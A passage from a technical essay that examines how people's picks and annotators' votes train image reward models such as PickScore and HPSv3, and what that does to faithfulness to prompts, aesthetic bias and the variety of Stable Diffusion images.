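| ImageReward | 61.1% | Crowd workers' rankings under written criteria |
| CLIP-H | 60.8% | Images and their captions |
| Aesthetics predictor | 56.8% | Ratings of how attractive images look |
| Chance | 56.8% | Nothing |

Chance is above 50% because of how the test treats ties. A predictor earns one point for the correct label, half a point if exactly one of the label and the prediction is a tie, and nothing otherwise. Always predicting a tie therefore earns half a point for each clear pick and a full point for each real tie. If 68 of the 500 pairs were ties, this strategy would score exactly 56.8%, which is probably where the figure comes from.

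The annotators were friends and colleagues of the researchers. They saw the prompts and the images but didn't know what each user had wanted the picture for. Kirstain and colleagues stress this difference and see the annotators' modest score as a reason to collect choices from the people who wrote the prompts.

Private intent probably explains some of the annotators' errors, but not why PickScore did better, because PickScore had no access to intent either. If that lead is real, the annotators missed something visible in the prompts and images, such as what this group of users generally liked. But the lead amounts to about a dozen test pairs, and each score has a sampling error of roughly two percentage points. The researchers also used the validation set to tune each model's threshold for declaring a tie, while the annotators had to rely on their own judgment. Kirstain and colleagues call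 PickScore's performance "superhuman", but they make clear that the comparison is with people guessing someone else's choice.

Personal taste could also account for many of the annotators' errors. A user who always prefers muted colors will surprise an annotator who likes bright ones, even if the prompt left nothing out. In *Personalize at Test Time*, Bai, Hu and colleagues (2026) studied 631 Pick-a-Pic users who had made many choices. They scored images on 50 visual dimensions and learned how much weight each user gave to each one. Their method correctly predicted 77.1% of unseen choices when each user had separate weights, compared with 69.5% when everyone shared one set and 50% for guessing.

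So a good part of what looks like noise in pooled preferences is consistent within a person, but it may not all be taste. Bai and colleagues describe holding out individual pairs, not whole prompts. Since the winning image stays on screen for the next choice, a held-out pair could share an image with a pair used to learn that user's weights. The weights might then reflect what the user wanted for one prompt.

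Some picks must also be careless or arbitrary. Showing users the same pair again a week later would be the simplest way to find out how many, but Kirstain and colleagues report no such test. Without it, we can't divide the 68.0% into intent, taste and noise.

PickScore is more reliable for comparing generators than for predicting individual picks. The researchers applied the rating system used in chess to 14,000 user choices to rank 45 combinations of a generator and a guidance scale. PickScore's ranking correlated at 0.79 with the users' ranking, compared with 0.31 for CLIP-H. As in the jaguar example, individual wishes largely cancel out over many choices, leaving a shared liking for gloss.

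### Did beauty matter?

The aesthetics predictor scored no better than chance, but users may still have cared about beauty. The predictor is a generic measure that rates an image without using the prompt, and it was trained on different people's judgments of different pictures.

The scoring may even have hidden a weak relationship. Suppose the predictor was right on about 55% of the clear picks. If it never declared a tie, it would score about 54%, assuming 68 ties as above. Calling every pair a tie would score higher, so tuning the threshold for accuracy could result in exactly that, and the score would then equal the chance figure.

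Other results suggest that looks did matter. When Kirstain and colleagues examined pairs on which PickScore and CLIP-H disagreed, they noticed that PickScore often chose the more attractive image, "at times, at the cost of faithfulness to the prompt", though they don't say how often. They also trained a version of PickScore that had to distinguish each image from images made for other prompts, much as in CLIP's original training, and its accuracy fell to 65.2%. The drop would make sense if both images in a pair usually fit the prompt well enough that the choice depends on something else.

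In a further test, the researchers generated 100 images for each of 100 prompts and took the image each scoring model scored highest. Human annotators preferred PickScore's selection to CLIP-H's 71.3% of the time and to the aesthetics predictor's 85.1% of the time. PickScore's selection had a higher aesthetics score than CLIP-H's for 68.5% of prompts, and a higher CLIP-H score than the aesthetics predictor's for 90.5%. PickScore thus balanced looks against fit with the prompt. The annotators again had not written the prompts, so the test does not show whether the original users would have been happier with PickScore's selections.

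The same test offers some evidence about the magic words in Midjourney prompts. Most of the 100 images came from prompts with added phrases such as "breathtaking" and "award-winning". Judges preferred PickScore's selection to a random image from the plain prompt 71.4% of the time, and to a random image from the full set of prompt templates 82.0% of the time. This suggests that the extra words made the images less appealing to these judges on average, although nobody directly compared images made with and without them.

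Mannering and colleagues found that PickScore had learned to assign higher scores to attractive faces. They took 100 photographs of faces and used software to vary 40 features one at a time, such as hair color, face shape and overall attractiveness. With the caption "a photo of a face", attractiveness had the strongest correlation with PickScore, at 0.64. The aesthetics predictor showed no such clear pattern. A generic measure of beauty can therefore miss a form of beauty that affects people's choices.

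The editing software may have changed more than attractiveness, so the exact figure may be inaccurate. The correlation persisted, though it was usually weaker, when the captions described each image in detail. Mannering and colleagues also used PickScore to fine-tune a small face generator. This training toward pooled preferences made its faces more alike. They became more attractive on average, as judged by another model, and noticeably younger and more often female.

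It can be hard to tell whether a choice favors beauty over the prompt or reflects a different reading of the prompt. *Debiased DPO for Diffusion Models* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) shows examples from the second version of Pick-a-Pic in which people chose the more photorealistic image even though it missed some details of style. The paper describes this as a gap between people's choices and their prompts. But some of these prompts contained terms such as "8k" and "hyper-detailed", so the users had, in a way, asked for realism. They may have cared more about that part of the prompt than the rest.

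### Guidance scale 9 over 3

Since the app varied the guidance scale, Kirstain and colleagues could check which settings won. For an early version of Stable Diffusion XL, images made at a scale of 9 usually beat images made at 3. (Stable Diffusion's scale usually starts at 1 for no extra guidance, so these settings correspond to $\beta = 8$ and $\beta = 2$ in the earlier formula.)

This result fits both explanations of a pick. Users may have preferred 9 because the images showed more of what they had asked for, or because stronger guidance also makes images more vivid, which Kirstain and colleagues suspect people like for its own sake.

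They based this suspicion on another experiment, in which annotators ranked images from nine combinations of a generator and a guidance scale, with captions of everyday photographs as prompts. The rankings had a correlation of −0.90 with a standard measure of how closely generated images resemble real photographs. The annotators consistently preferred the generators whose images looked less like real photographs. Vividness is a plausible explanation, but the experiment did not vary it separately from fit with the prompt.

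The preference for strong guidance probably has a limit. *Guidance Matters* (2026) generated images for 100 Pick-a-Pic prompts at guidance scales from 5.5 to 20. Several automatic scores kept rising across this range, even as colors became oversaturated and flaws appeared. PickScore and the aesthetics predictor were the exceptions. PickScore may have differed because Pick-a-Pic users saw images made at many scales and rejected the garish ones often enough for it to learn from their choices.

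Strong guidance makes a model's images less varied, but users could not see this in a pair because each pair contained only one image from each setting. Someone comparing one picture made at a guidance scale of 9 with one made at 3 cannot tell that the next ten pictures at 9 will resemble the first. A company that chose its guidance scale by counting wins in these comparisons would get less varied sets of candidate images, even if every user valued variety.

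### Asking about each quality separately

Researchers can ask people about the reasons for their choices instead of inferring them. In *What Makes a Good Generated Image?*, Parthasarathy, Collins and Stephenson (2025) had more than 40 AI researchers compare pairs of images on six qualities and then say which image was better overall. The qualities were aesthetics, composition, style, anatomy, the absence of visual glitches, and whether the image contained the objects in the prompt. Composition meant following the prompt's instructions about the position and number of objects.

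Overall preference correlated strongly with every quality except the presence of the right objects. Aesthetics had one of the strongest correlations. Parthasarathy and colleagues suggest that people may care relatively little whether an image contains the right objects.

A less surprising explanation is that both images usually had the right objects. If both pictures of "a tiger standing by some flowers" contain a tiger and flowers, the objects can't explain why someone preferred one of them, even if a missing tiger would have bothered that person. The strong correlation with composition supports this explanation, since composition is also a form of faithfulness to the prompt. Also, a single rater gave all seven answers for each pair. Someone who liked an image overall may have rated it generously on everything, which would inflate the correlations.

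Mannering and colleagues reduced this problem by giving different instructions to different people. They asked 47 participants to rank sets of four faces, either by "image fidelity/quality" or by "aesthetic preference". The participants believed that all the faces were AI-generated, but two in each set were real photographs. The researchers compared only those two, assuming that real photographs are about equally realistic.

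Participants tended to rank faces they found more attractive higher, both when asked about quality and when the instruction mentioned aesthetic preference, but the tendency was stronger in the second case (p = 0.028). They rated attractiveness after ranking the faces, so their rankings may have influenced those ratings. Still, the difference between the instructions suggests that an image's appeal could have considerable influence on choices in Pick-a-Pic, where users were asked what they "personally prefer".

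None of these raters had written the prompts, so they could judge whether a picture contained a tiger but not whether it was the tiger someone had imagined for a birthday card. To measure how much that matters, researchers would need to ask people who wrote the prompts to rate their own candidate images on each quality, including how well each image matches what they had in mind, before they choose one.

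## Human Preference Score: Discord selections as labels, and a test with requests for ugly images

The Human Preference Score (HPS), a reward model from slightly earlier in 2023 than Pick-a-Pic, was trained on selections people made while using a Discord bot to make pictures. Pick-a-Pic instead asked its users for a preference. The third version of HPS, HPSv3, combines users' selections with the votes of recruited annotators. In a 2026 test, HPSv3 usually scored a polished image above an unattractive one, even when the prompt explicitly asked for the unattractive one.

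### Picks from a Discord bot

The Discord bot ran on the Stable Foundation server, where people tried out Stable Diffusion. A user typed a prompt, the bot returned up to four images, and the user could send one back with the same prompt to get refined versions of it. For *Human Preference Score* (2023), Wu, Sun and colleagues downloaded the chat history and extracted 25,205 of these choices, made by 2,659 users. In 94% of cases, the user had chosen from four images.

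Users made this kind of pick when they wanted the bot to keep working on an image, so it resembles a Midjourney variation request more than an upscale. It shows which image the user thought was the best starting point, which could be one with the right composition but a mangled hand. The images in each set differed only in their seeds, so these users never chose between guidance scales, as Pick-a-Pic users sometimes did.

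Wu and colleagues trained a version of CLIP on 20,205 of the choices. Training raised the similarity between the prompt and the chosen image and lowered it for the other images in the set. HPS is this similarity, on a scale where a perfect match would be 100. They then tested how often various predictors could identify the chosen image in the remaining 5,000 sets:

| Predictor | Correct |
|---|---|
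| HPS | 43.5% |
| Human participants | 42.0% |
| CLIP, before this training | 32.9% |
| Aesthetics predictor | 31.4% |
| Chance | 26.1% |

As with Pick-a-Pic, the model did slightly better than people guessing someone else's choice, and both were often wrong. CLIP and the aesthetics predictor each beat chance by a few points, so both how well an image matched the prompt and how good it looked seem to have influenced these choices. This test has no ties, which may explain why the aesthetics predictor did better here than on Pick-a-Pic.

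HPS gives more weight than CLIP to how an image looks and less to whether it literally matches the prompt. Wu and colleagues compare this to the "alignment tax" in language models, where training toward human preferences makes the model worse at some other tasks.

### Steering Stable Diffusion away from "weird" images

The researchers' main use for HPS was to improve Stable Diffusion. They took images from DiffusionDB, a public collection of prompts and results, and scored all the images made from each prompt. The top image $I^*$ entered the training data as a preferred example if

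$$\frac{e^{\text{HPS}(I^*)}}{\sum_{I} e^{\text{HPS}(I)}} > \frac{2}{n}$$

where $n$ is the number of images for that prompt. The left side is the Luce choice rule with HPS as the value, so the image's predicted chance of being the pick had to be more than twice what it would be by luck. With four images, that means more than 50%. The same rule with the signs of the scores reversed identified the worst images. This gave 37,572 preferred examples and 21,108 rejected ones.

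Wu and colleagues added the words "Weird image." to the start of each rejected image's caption and fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on both groups, which taught it to associate the phrase with rejected pictures. When generating new images, they put the phrase where the guidance formula normally has an empty prompt:

$$\epsilon_{\text{guided}} = \epsilon_{\text{prompt}} + \beta\,\left(\epsilon_{\text{prompt}} - \epsilon_{\text{weird}}\right)$$

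Each step then moves the picture toward the prompt and away from whatever the model has learned to call weird.

Five people compared images from the adapted and original models on 100 prompts and chose the image that better matched the prompt writer's intention. The adapted model won the majority vote on 72 prompts. The adaptation helped most when the original image had obvious flaws, such as distorted limbs, and did little for images that were already good.

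It is unclear how much of this improvement came from users' picks, because the training data also included about 200,000 web images that the aesthetics predictor had rated highly. The researchers trained a control model on those images alone, but they showed only sample pictures from it and did not include it in the vote.

### One pick becomes three pairs

For the second version of the score, Wu, Hao and colleagues (2023) collected 798,090 preference choices, this time from annotators. In *HPSv3*, Ma, Shui and colleagues (2025) included users' selections again. Their dataset, HPDv3, has 1.08 million images and 1.17 million comparisons. It includes 331,955 images from Midjourney's Discord server, or about 83,000 grids of four, each labeled with the user's own selection. The paper doesn't specify which action counted as a selection, although an upscale and a variation request mean different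 things.

HPSv3 learns from pairs of images, so each grid has to be split into pairs. If a user picks image $a$ from a grid of $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$, the pick yields three pairs, in which $a$ beats $b$, $a$ beats $c$ and $a$ beats $d$. It doesn't show how $b$, $c$ and $d$ compare with one another. A full ranking of the grid would give six pairs.

If people choose according to the Luce rule, splitting the grid does not distort the estimated values. The chances of picking $a$ and $b$ have the same denominator, so it cancels:

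$$\frac{P(a \mid S)}{P(b \mid S)} = \frac{e^{v_a}}{e^{v_b}}$$

So among grids where the user picked either $a$ or $b$, they chose $a$ exactly as often as Bradley–Terry predicts for the two images alone.

The method does distort the values when a grid contains near-duplicates and people treat them as one option. Take the earlier "jaguar" example, in which 45% of users pick the animal over the car, and suppose the grid has one animal and three nearly identical cars. If the extra cars don't affect anyone's choice, 45% still pick the animal. Each of these users creates three pairs in which the animal beats a car. The other 55% each create only one pair in which a car beats the animal, because their other two pairs compare cars with cars. The animal therefore wins 71% of the pairs between an animal and a car, even though most users preferred a car. This error favors variety because it raises the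 value of whichever kind of image is rare in the grid.

Splitting the grid also makes one decision look like three, so a single misclick creates three wrong labels. The labels don't distinguish an image the user almost chose from one the user would never have chosen.

### A user's pick and a panel's vote

For the rest of HPDv3, Ma and colleagues had between 9 and 19 annotators judge each pair. To qualify, annotators had to agree with a panel of professional artists on at least 16 of 20 test pairs. The training data included only pairs with a confidence above 95%. Confidence differs from the share of votes, since one example had a confidence of 98% when eight of nine annotators (89%) agreed.

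A Midjourney user who picks an image knows what the image is for, but the choice is one person's unchecked vote and may be careless. A panel is much less likely to choose an image by accident, but the annotators can infer its purpose only from the prompt.

The filter widens this difference. Suppose nine annotators judge a pair and the researchers keep it only if all nine agree. If 95% of people would prefer the same image, the pair has a 63% chance of being kept. The chance falls to about 8% if 75% would prefer the same image, and to only about 0.5% if the split is 55 to 45, as for "jaguar". The pairs that remain mostly show differences that nearly everyone judges the same way. The filter removes careless votes, but also disagreements caused by taste or by different readings of the prompt.

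The written guidelines probably also led the panel to favor attractive images. Annotators were told to weigh detail, artistry and aesthetics, and warned "do not only consider the text and image correlation". Midjourney users choosing images for their own use had no such instructions.

The final training mix drew on several older datasets as well:

| Source | Pairs | Who chose |
|---|---|---|
| HPDv3, including real photographs | 652,000 | Annotators |
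| HPDv2, after filtering | 250,000 | Annotators |
| ImageReward | 120,000 | Annotators |
| Pick-a-Pic | 350,000 | People who wrote the prompt |
| Midjourney | 150,000 | Midjourney users |

About a third of the pairs therefore came from users' own choices, and a tenth from Midjourney.

Ma and colleagues also trained the same model on one older dataset at a time, which shows how interchangeable the two kinds of label are. The version trained on Pick-a-Pic predicted 80.2% of the annotators' choices in HPDv2, almost as many as the version trained on HPDv2 itself (82.3%). The HPDv2 version predicted only 64.4% of Pick-a-Pic users' choices, compared with 70.6% for the Pick-a-Pic version. Users' picks seem to reflect most of the preferences that annotators share, plus something that annotators' votes lack. This could be intent or personal taste, but the two datasets also differ in prompts and images.

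### Scores with a margin of error

PickScore gives each image one number. HPSv3 estimates a bell curve of possible scores, with a center $\mu$ and a width $\sigma$ that depend on the image and the prompt. The predicted chance that someone prefers image 1 to image 2 is

$$P(x_1 \succ x_2) = \iint \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_1 - r_2)}}\;\mathcal{N}(r_1; \mu_1, \sigma_1)\;\mathcal{N}(r_2; \mu_2, \sigma_2)\;dr_1\,dr_2$$

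where $\mathcal{N}$ is the bell curve and $r_1$ and $r_2$ are possible scores of the two images. This is the Bradley–Terry formula averaged over every score the two images might have. The loss is $-\ln P$ for the image that won.

Suppose the centers are 2 apart. If neither curve has any width, the formula gives the better image an 88% chance of being chosen, and the loss is 0.13 if the label matches that prediction and 2.13 if it doesn't. If both have a width of 2, the chance falls to about 73% and the losses become 0.32 and 1.29. Widening the curves raises the loss a little when the label matches the prediction and lowers it more when the label contradicts it. Training therefore tends to widen the curves for images whose labels are hard to predict, which reduces the effect of accidental clicks.

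This loss improved accuracy over the ordinary loss by 2.2 percentage points on Pick-a-Pic and by 0.7 points or less on the other three test sets. The gain was largest on Pick-a-Pic, which makes sense because individual picks are noisier than filtered votes, but it amounts to only 11 of the 500 pairs in that test set.

The approach resembles Siththaranjan and colleagues' proposal to estimate a spread of scores when people want different things, but Ma and colleagues describe the spread as a way to handle annotators' uncertainty and errors. A picture of a car made for the prompt "jaguar" could have a wide spread because users disagree about what the word means or because they clicked carelessly, and the model can't separate these causes. Anyone who ranks images by a single HPSv3 score loses the spread in either case.

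### Asking for unattractive pictures

Users usually request images that most people would find attractive, so it is hard to tell whether a reward model has learned to score images by the request or by general taste. In *Universal Aesthetic Alignment Narrows Artistic Expression*, Guo, Qian and colleagues (2026) separated the two by requesting images that most people would find unattractive.

They started with 300 captions of everyday photographs. For each caption, they randomly chose two to four visual qualities, such as lighting, color or emotion, and found an existing rating guide's description of a bad image for each quality. A language model then worked these descriptions into the caption. One resulting prompt was for a blurry, noisy, flat picture of a pizza. Ten generators made one image from each plain caption and one from each altered prompt.

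To check faithfulness, a large AI model, Qwen3-VL, judged which of a generator's two images better fit the altered prompt, and its judgments agreed closely with people's. To measure conventional attractiveness, Guo and colleagues scored both images with HPSv3 against the plain caption. A generator that follows instructions should therefore score much lower with the altered prompt:

| Generator | Further training | Plain caption | Unattractive prompt |
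|---|---|---|---|
| Flux Dev | Base version, probably already tuned for looks | 12.2 | 9.1 |
| DanceFlux | Toward high HPSv2.1 and CLIP scores | 13.9 | 12.8 |
| PrefFlux | Toward following complex prompts | 13.0 | 10.2 |
| Flux Krea | Toward its developers' own taste | 12.1 | 7.7 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | Base version | 8.5 | 4.4 |
| Playground 2.5 | Toward attractive images | 11.3 | 7.1 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | Base version | 11.7 | 6.5 |
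| Same, GenEval version | Toward following prompts | 11.5 | 6.6 |
| Same, PickScore version | Toward high PickScore values | 13.5 | 10.7 |
| Nano Banana | Not public | 12.1 | 2.7 |

DanceFlux hardly responded to the request. About 64% of the time, its image from the unattractive prompt fit that prompt no better than its ordinary image did. Flux Krea, whose developer objects to standard aesthetic filters, followed the prompts best among the Flux models. Guo and colleagues did not measure variety directly, but DanceFlux made images more alike across prompts, because it produced polished images even when prompts asked for quite different moods and finishes.

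They also gave reward models both images and the altered prompt, to see how often each model preferred the image that Qwen3-VL had judged more faithful:

| Model | Preference labels in its training | Chose the faithful image |
|---|---|---|
| BLIP | None (images and captions) | 96.5% |
| CLIP | None (images and captions) | 91.3% |
| PickScore | Users' picks | 85.1% |
| HPS | Users' picks | 83.5% |
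| ImageReward | Annotators | 76.2% |
| MPS | Annotators | 70.6% |
| HPSv2.1 | Annotators | 56.5% |
| HPSv3 | Annotators and users' picks | 38.1% |

BLIP and CLIP, which only measure how well images and texts match, did best, so the prompts can't have been too complicated for models of this type. Preference training is therefore the most likely reason the others did worse. HPSv3 did worse than chance, which means it systematically gave the higher score to the image that did not follow the request.

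The researchers found a similar result with emotions. They generated happy faces and edited them to look angry, afraid or sad. When the prompt described an angry face, HPSv3 scored the angry version higher than the happy one only 19% of the time, while BLIP did so 96% of the time. Only the negative faces were edited, so HPSv3's scores may partly reflect traces left by the software. A separate test without editing supports the main finding, at least for generators. When prompts described a neutral scene and named the emotion in a single word, DanceFlux made convincingly happy faces but usually failed at angry, frightened and sad ones.

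### A blurred photograph, a Munch and a Matisse

Generated images may be ugly by accident, so Guo and colleagues also used 2,928 real photographs in which blur, grain or strange lighting appeared to be deliberate. An AI model wrote two captions for each photograph, one that included the style and one that described only the content. A generator then made a clean picture from the second caption. When HPSv3 scored the photograph and the clean picture against the caption that included the style, it gave the clean picture 5.90 points more on average. If we ignore the widths of the curves, a gap that large amounts to a prediction that 99.7% of people would prefer the clean picture.

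The two pictures differ in source as well as style, because one is a photograph and the other comes from a generator. Some of the gap could reflect a general preference for the polish of AI images. Running the same test with sharp, well-lit photographs would show how much. But the gap varied with the style, reaching 13.2 points for the look of degraded film, so style probably matters a good deal.

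Paintings also scored low. On their conference poster, Guo and colleagues show Matisse's *Luxe, Calme et Volupté* with a score of 1.73 and Munch's *The Scream* with 5.23, while high-scoring AI images get 10 to 15. About 10,000 paintings averaged 5.86, which would put them between Hunyuan (8.19) and Stable Diffusion 3 (5.31) in Ma and colleagues' ranking of generators.

These striking numbers are weaker evidence than the photographs because HPSv3 was trained on pairs of images with the same prompt, which doesn't directly fix how scores for different prompts should compare. A fairer test would compare each painting with an image generated from the same caption. Guo and colleagues argue that reward models could understand the paintings, because BLIP matched them to their captions almost perfectly. That result shows that the captions were accurate, but not that HPSv3, a different model, recognized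 what was in the paintings.

### Should instructions outrank general taste?

Guo and colleagues accept that a generator may favor popular taste by default, but they object when it keeps doing so after the user has asked for something else. They see image generators as tools that extend what a person can do, so they think an explicit request should outrank an average of other people's preferences. They also worry about *reversed alignment*, their term for users learning to treat gloss as the correct result because they keep getting glossy pictures. Their poster describes a further loop in which glossy pictures fill social media, shape public taste, and influence the next round of preference data. The DALL-E experiment showed that people adapt their prompts to a generator, but nobody has yet shown that their taste in pictures shifts in the same way.

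The best reply is that a generator needs some default, and it should suit most requests. Someone who types "jaguar" without specifying the lighting will probably prefer good lighting to bad. For ordinary prompts, people also tend to prefer images that follow the instructions. *Free Lunch Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models without Preference Image Pairs* (2025) gives an example in which annotators compare two images from the same prompt and prefer the one with both requested portals. The prompts for unattractive images came from a rating guide, not from users, so the test doesn't show how often following a real user's instructions conflicts with making an image people like. If that conflict is rare, a company might reasonably work on other problems.

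This reply justifies making attractive images by default, but not ignoring someone who explicitly asks for a blurry picture. It would be stronger if obeying such requests made ordinary images worse. Nano Banana's scores suggest that it doesn't have to. The model scored about as well as Flux Dev on plain captions, and its score still fell by more than nine points when the prompt asked for something unattractive. Guo and colleagues have the better argument on this narrower question.

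Li (2026) argues in *We Built a Salon, We Called It Alignment* that a reward model trained on Parisian taste in the 1860s would have scored Manet's *Olympia* below the average academic painting. Impressionism, Cubism and other movements that overturned an established style first met with rejection, so Li concludes that a generator trained to avoid rejection will suppress the beginnings of new movements. Li doesn't think a better reward model would solve this and proposes that people give the generator constraints to work within.

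The argument is a plausible warning against using present taste as the only target. But a movement that overturns an established style will almost by definition displease people who like that style, so the historical pattern proves less than it seems to. Most rejected pictures also don't start movements, and a low score can't identify the few that might. In practice, an artist with an unpopular idea needs the generator to carry it out when asked, and Guo and colleagues tested whether generators do.

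### How much of the bias comes from picks

HPSv3's results can't show whether users' picks caused its bias, because two-thirds of its training pairs came from annotators. Its training on real photographs may also have contributed, since Ma and colleagues kept only photographs in the top 10% of their category for visual appeal.

The other reward models provide some indirect evidence. PickScore and HPS, which learned only from picks, chose the faithful image far more often than HPSv2.1, which learned from annotators. Annotators who see only the prompt, and whose guidelines stress looks, may well produce a stronger bias than people choosing pictures for themselves. But although all three models are fine-tuned versions of CLIP, they also differ in the images, prompts and amount of data they learned from.

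Picks do not seem neutral either. HPS, which started from a CLIP model of the same size as the one in the test, was 83.5% accurate, compared with 91.3% for CLIP. Training Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium toward high PickScore values made its supposedly unattractive images much more attractive, raising their score from 6.5 to 10.7. Qwen3-VL's judgments showed no significant drop in how often the trained model followed the prompts, however. Its images still moved in the requested direction, but not as far.

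A direct test would be to train the same model once on the Midjourney pairs and once on the panel's votes, then give both versions the prompts for unattractive images. Ma and colleagues have already trained a version of HPSv3 on Pick-a-Pic alone, so part of this experiment would only require running the prompts.

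## Fine-tuning Stable Diffusion on Pick-a-Pic choices

PickScore and HPS rate images that a generator has already made. Researchers can also use people's picks to train the generator itself to make more images like the ones chosen. A common method is *direct preference optimization* (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues introduced for language models in 2023. Wallace, Dang and colleagues (2024) adapted it to diffusion models as Diffusion-DPO. They tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 and the larger Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL) on Pick-a-Pic, in which people chose between images generated from their own prompts.

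### From picks to a training rule

The aim is a generator whose images people value highly but that stays close to the original, which already knows how to make pictures. If $r(x, c)$ is the value of image $x$ for prompt $c$, training should find the generator $p$ that maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim p}\left[r(x, c)\right] - \lambda\, D_{\text{KL}}\left(p \,\|\, p_{\text{ref}}\right)$$

The first term is the average value of the generator's images. The second is a penalty for moving away from the original generator $p_{\text{ref}}$, where $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how much the two sets of probabilities differ and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The solution is

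$$p^*(x \mid c) = \frac{1}{Z(c)}\; p_{\text{ref}}(x \mid c)\; e^{r(x, c)/\lambda}$$

where $Z(c)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. At $\lambda = 1$ this is the Luce choice rule, weighted by how often the original generator makes each image.

Suppose the original generator produces cars for the prompt "jaguar" half the time, and pooled picks give the car a score 0.21 higher than the animal, as in the earlier example. At $\lambda = 1$, the tuned generator produces cars 55% of the time, the same share as in the picks. At $\lambda = 0.1$, it produces them 89% of the time. With a weak penalty, the generator therefore makes cars much more often than people picked them, even though nobody's preference has become stronger.

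The older way to reach this solution is to train a reward model and then use reinforcement learning to raise its scores. DPO avoids the separate reward model by rearranging the solution:

$$r(x, c) = \lambda \ln \frac{p^*(x \mid c)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x \mid c)} + \lambda \ln Z(c)$$

An image's value now depends on how much more likely the tuned generator is to make it than the original was. The last term is hard to compute, but it is the same for every image made from one prompt. Bradley–Terry uses only the difference between two values, so the term cancels. For a preferred image $x_w$ and a rejected image $x_l$, the loss is

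$$L = -\ln \sigma\left(\lambda \ln \frac{p(x_w \mid c)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x_w \mid c)} - \lambda \ln \frac{p(x_l \mid c)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x_l \mid c)}\right)$$

with $\sigma(z) = 1/(1 + e^{-z})$. Training lowers this loss by making the preferred image relatively more likely.

### Denoising errors in place of likelihoods

A diffusion model can reach the same image by a vast number of denoising routes, so the image's probability is impractical to compute. Diffusion-DPO uses denoising errors instead. It adds a known amount of random noise to both images in a pair, then has the tuned model and a frozen copy of the original each predict that noise. If a model predicts the noise in an image accurately, the image is roughly the kind that model tends to make.

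Let $e_w$ and $e_l$ be the tuned model's squared errors on the preferred and rejected images, and let $e_w^{\text{ref}}$ and $e_l^{\text{ref}}$ be the original's. In a simplified form that Karthik, Coskun and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Ranked Preference Optimization for Text-to-Image Generation*, also use, the loss is

$$L = -\ln \sigma\left(-k\left[(e_w - e_w^{\text{ref}}) - (e_l - e_l^{\text{ref}})\right]\right)$$

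where $k$ plays the part of $\lambda$. Training repeats this with random pairs and random amounts of noise. The result is an upper bound on the exact DPO loss, so lowering it is a reasonable substitute for lowering the loss itself.

Here is an example with made-up errors and $k = 500$. The original model's error is 0.100 on both images.

| Tuned model | Error on preferred image | Error on rejected image | Loss |
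|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.69 |
| Better at the preferred image | 0.098 | 0.101 | 0.20 |
| Worse at both images | 0.102 | 0.105 | 0.20 |

The last two rows have the same loss because the loss depends only on the gap between the images. A model can therefore lower its loss even as its error on the preferred images rises, provided its error on the rejected ones rises faster. *Diffusion-SDPO* (2025) reports that as training continued, the error on preferred images could keep rising while the gap widened, and the pictures became more oversaturated and distorted.

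### How much the tuned models improved

The second version of Pick-a-Pic covers 58,960 prompts and contains roughly 850,000 pairs without ties. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran Diffusion-DPO on those pairs in *Geometry-Aware Preference Optimization for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*. Training took about 2,000 steps of 2,048 pairs each, or nearly five passes through the data, which was about 200 hours on one high-end GPU.

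In the original human evaluation, raters preferred the tuned SDXL to the untuned version about 70% of the time on one set of prompts and 65% on another. On the first set, they preferred it at similar rates when judging only visual appeal or only how well the image matched the prompt. These raters also had not written the prompts.

Automatic scores suggest that the kind of improvement depended on the starting model. Jiang, Wen and Liu (2026), in *Rethinking Preference Alignment for Diffusion Models with Classifier-Free Guidance*, compared the tuned models with their originals on 424 Pick-a-Pic test prompts:

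| Scoring model | Tuned SDXL wins | Tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 wins |
|---|---|---|
| PickScore | 71.7% | 76.4% |
| HPSv2 | 77.6% | 67.7% |
| CLIP (match with the prompt) | 61.6% | 55.9% |
| Aesthetics predictor (looks alone) | 53.3% | 65.1% |

After training on the same choices, SDXL gained more in prompt match, and Stable Diffusion 1.5 gained more in visual quality. One likely reason is that the Pick-a-Pic images generally look better than those Stable Diffusion 1.5 produces, as Jiang and colleagues note, so that model had more to learn from them about visual quality.

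When both models learned from the same choices, people may also find it harder to tell which one's images match the prompt better. *Direct Diffusion Score Preference Optimization via Stepwise Contrastive Policy-Pair Supervision* (2025) describes a test in which 15 raters compared a newer method with Diffusion-DPO on SDXL. On prompt match, they preferred the newer method in 29.3% of comparisons and Diffusion-DPO in 22.9%, and called 47.8% ties.

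### Tuning compared with drawing more images

Someone who wants a better picture can also keep the original model and generate more candidates. The Diffusion-DPO paper reports how many this takes. For each of 500 prompts, images were drawn from the original model until one had a higher PickScore than a single image from the tuned model. The median was 3 draws for SDXL and 7 for Stable Diffusion 1.5.

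For a typical prompt, one image from the tuned SDXL was about as good, by this measure, as the best of a small grid from the original. But the averages were much higher, at 13.7 and 25.6 draws, because some prompts needed far more. For 7% of prompts with SDXL and 16% with the older model, 100 draws were not enough. PickScore may exaggerate the advantage of tuning, since it was trained on choices by users of the same app.

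A user who picks from a grid of four rejects three images for one purpose, without changing the generator. Tuning makes the generator less likely to produce, for everyone, images like those earlier users rejected. The original generator makes cars and animals equally often, so a user who wants the animal has a 94% chance of finding at least one in the grid. When 89% of the images are cars, the chance drops to 37%. The user can still pick, but often only among cars, and those picks could become training data for the next model.

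### Measured losses of variety

The clearest before-and-after figures come from models trained directly for high PickScore values rather than with DPO. In *Beyond the Dirac Delta*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) used GRPO, a reinforcement learning method in which the generator makes a group of images for each prompt and training favors those that score above the group's average. They measured variety with DreamSim, a model that estimates how different two images look to people.

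Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning*, examined variety across prompts instead. They wrote 3,200 prompts that explicitly asked for different faces, art styles, layouts or lighting, and checked how much of that range appeared in the images. Their generator was Flux, and their reward model was HPSv2.1. Higher numbers in this table mean more variety:

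| Generator and tuning method | Reward model | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, GRPO | PickScore | DreamSim | 0.748 | 0.380 |
| Same, with a penalty for leaving the original | PickScore | DreamSim | 0.748 | 0.415 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, GRPO | PickScore | DreamSim | 0.647 | 0.376 |
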